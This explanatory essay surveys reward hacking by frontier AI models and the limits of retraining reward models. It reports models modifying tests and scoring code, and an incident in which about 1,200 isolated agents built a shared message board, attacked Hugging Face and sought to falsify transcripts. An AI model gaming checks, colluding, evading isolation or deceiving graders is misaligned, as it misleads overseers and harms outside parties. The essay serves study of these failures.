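The most capable models exploit the tests that outside evaluators give them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes models that modified tests or scoring code, or found the existing answer the scorer was checking their work against. Instructions did not reliably help. On one task, according to figures Rogero reproduces, a model hacked the reward in 80% of attempts. The rate fell to 70% when the prompt asked it not to reward hack, but rose to 95% when the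 prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer would have intended.

A year later, cheating had become common enough to make METR's main measurement unreliable. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated attempts to cheat.

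| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure. Still, the first and last rows come from the same runs, and counting every pass, which is the proxy, gives a result more than 20 times higher than counting only passes within the rules.

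Cheating also seems especially common on long tasks. METR (2026) reported in June that agents had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than 8 hours. This fits the argument about length, but long tasks are usually harder too, and models may cheat more when they are stuck. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which some models that did not hack standard tasks did so on harder versions.

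Published hacking rates do not show a steady rise with capability. Of the studies that Rogero compares, one by the software company Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same general pattern, except in Anthropic's Claude models. *SpecBench* found less hacking overall in more capable models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured the lowest rates in two older Claude models, but METR found that a later one, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to hack the reward in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. These figures come from different tasks and prompts, so they can't establish a trend.

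A falling rate of misbehaviour would also be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would detect any worse tendencies. If later models showed much less of this behaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

The most elaborate case so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company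 that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They believed the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag, so they spent most of their later effort looking for ways to falsify the transcripts. METR believes that OpenAI had not implemented such a check and that the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

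Habits such as padding develop because a grader has rewarded them, but these agents acted on a mistaken belief about the scorer. This behavior is much better evidence than a high score would be that a model represents a grader and tries to satisfy it. It also fits the strict definition of adversarial Goodhart more closely than the failures in the controlled experiments on overoptimization do.

The message board also removed a limit on how quickly tricks spread. When runs are separate, a trick discovered by one run in 10,000 doesn't affect the other 9,999 until training reinforces it. Once agents can share what they find, the trick is available to all of them immediately. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, in part because some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others.

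These investigations examined trained models and did not track true reward during training, so they cannot show whether the developers used a KL penalty, whether an earlier checkpoint would have behaved better, or which limit failed, if any was in place. METR's investigation of the July attack did not cover earlier incidents that occurred during training. Rogero, citing a talk by OpenAI staff, reports that models had exploited the same internal system for more than two months, and that OpenAI continued training after it found and patched the problem. He concludes that training reinforced the behaviour, which is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed it. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether it emerged suddenly.

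### Whether better graders and retraining can keep pace

A fixed reward model is the worst case for a long training run, but developers do not have to keep it fixed. They can use a larger reward model, as the experiments on grader size suggest, or pause training at intervals to collect comparisons of the policy's current outputs and train a new reward model on them.

In Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated retraining, k rounds add βd log k to the gold score. The table below shows how much this could help in principle, using the illustrative α and β and a total distance equal to the distance at which a single round peaks. In the last column, each round instead continues to its own peak.

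| Rounds | Gain over the same total distance | Gain if every round continues to its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 2.12 | 3.55 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 8.87 |

In the middle column, the second round adds 0.61 but the tenth adds only 0.09. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes from Gao and colleagues' analysis that retraining slows overoptimization but brings diminishing gains. In the last column, each round adds as much as the one before. If that column were right, a developer could keep pace with any amount of reinforcement learning by retraining often enough.

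Everything then depends on α and β staying the same, which means that each new reward model must be as accurate on the policy's latest outputs as the original was on the first ones. Maintaining that accuracy becomes harder as the policy improves, because the people or models that label the comparisons have to judge better and more complicated work. Rogero cites a 2026 paper by the Qwen team at Alibaba, *The Verification Horizon*, which reports that reward hacking becomes more common as coding agents' work begins to exceed what the verifiers can check. The team found that penalizing known hacking patterns during training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

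Retraining can also pass an error on instead of correcting it. A reward model that OpenAI had trained to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. According to Rogero's account of OpenAI's explanation, models trained on this reward mentioned such creatures more often, and OpenAI then used their outputs to fine-tune new models, which developed the same fixation. That error was harmless and easy to see. If labelers miss an error, the next reward model will learn from their new comparisons to reward it too.

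Cost is another obstacle. Ackermann and colleagues mention updating the proxy during training as one way to keep it accurate, and describe the KL penalty as an alternative when this is too expensive. People can compare 48-token summaries fairly cheaply, but comparing two attempts at a task that takes a skilled person 8 hours could take an expert much of a day. A policy that learns quickly may also need new comparisons many times in a single run. Judge models can do this work faster, but they make their own errors, which further training can exploit.
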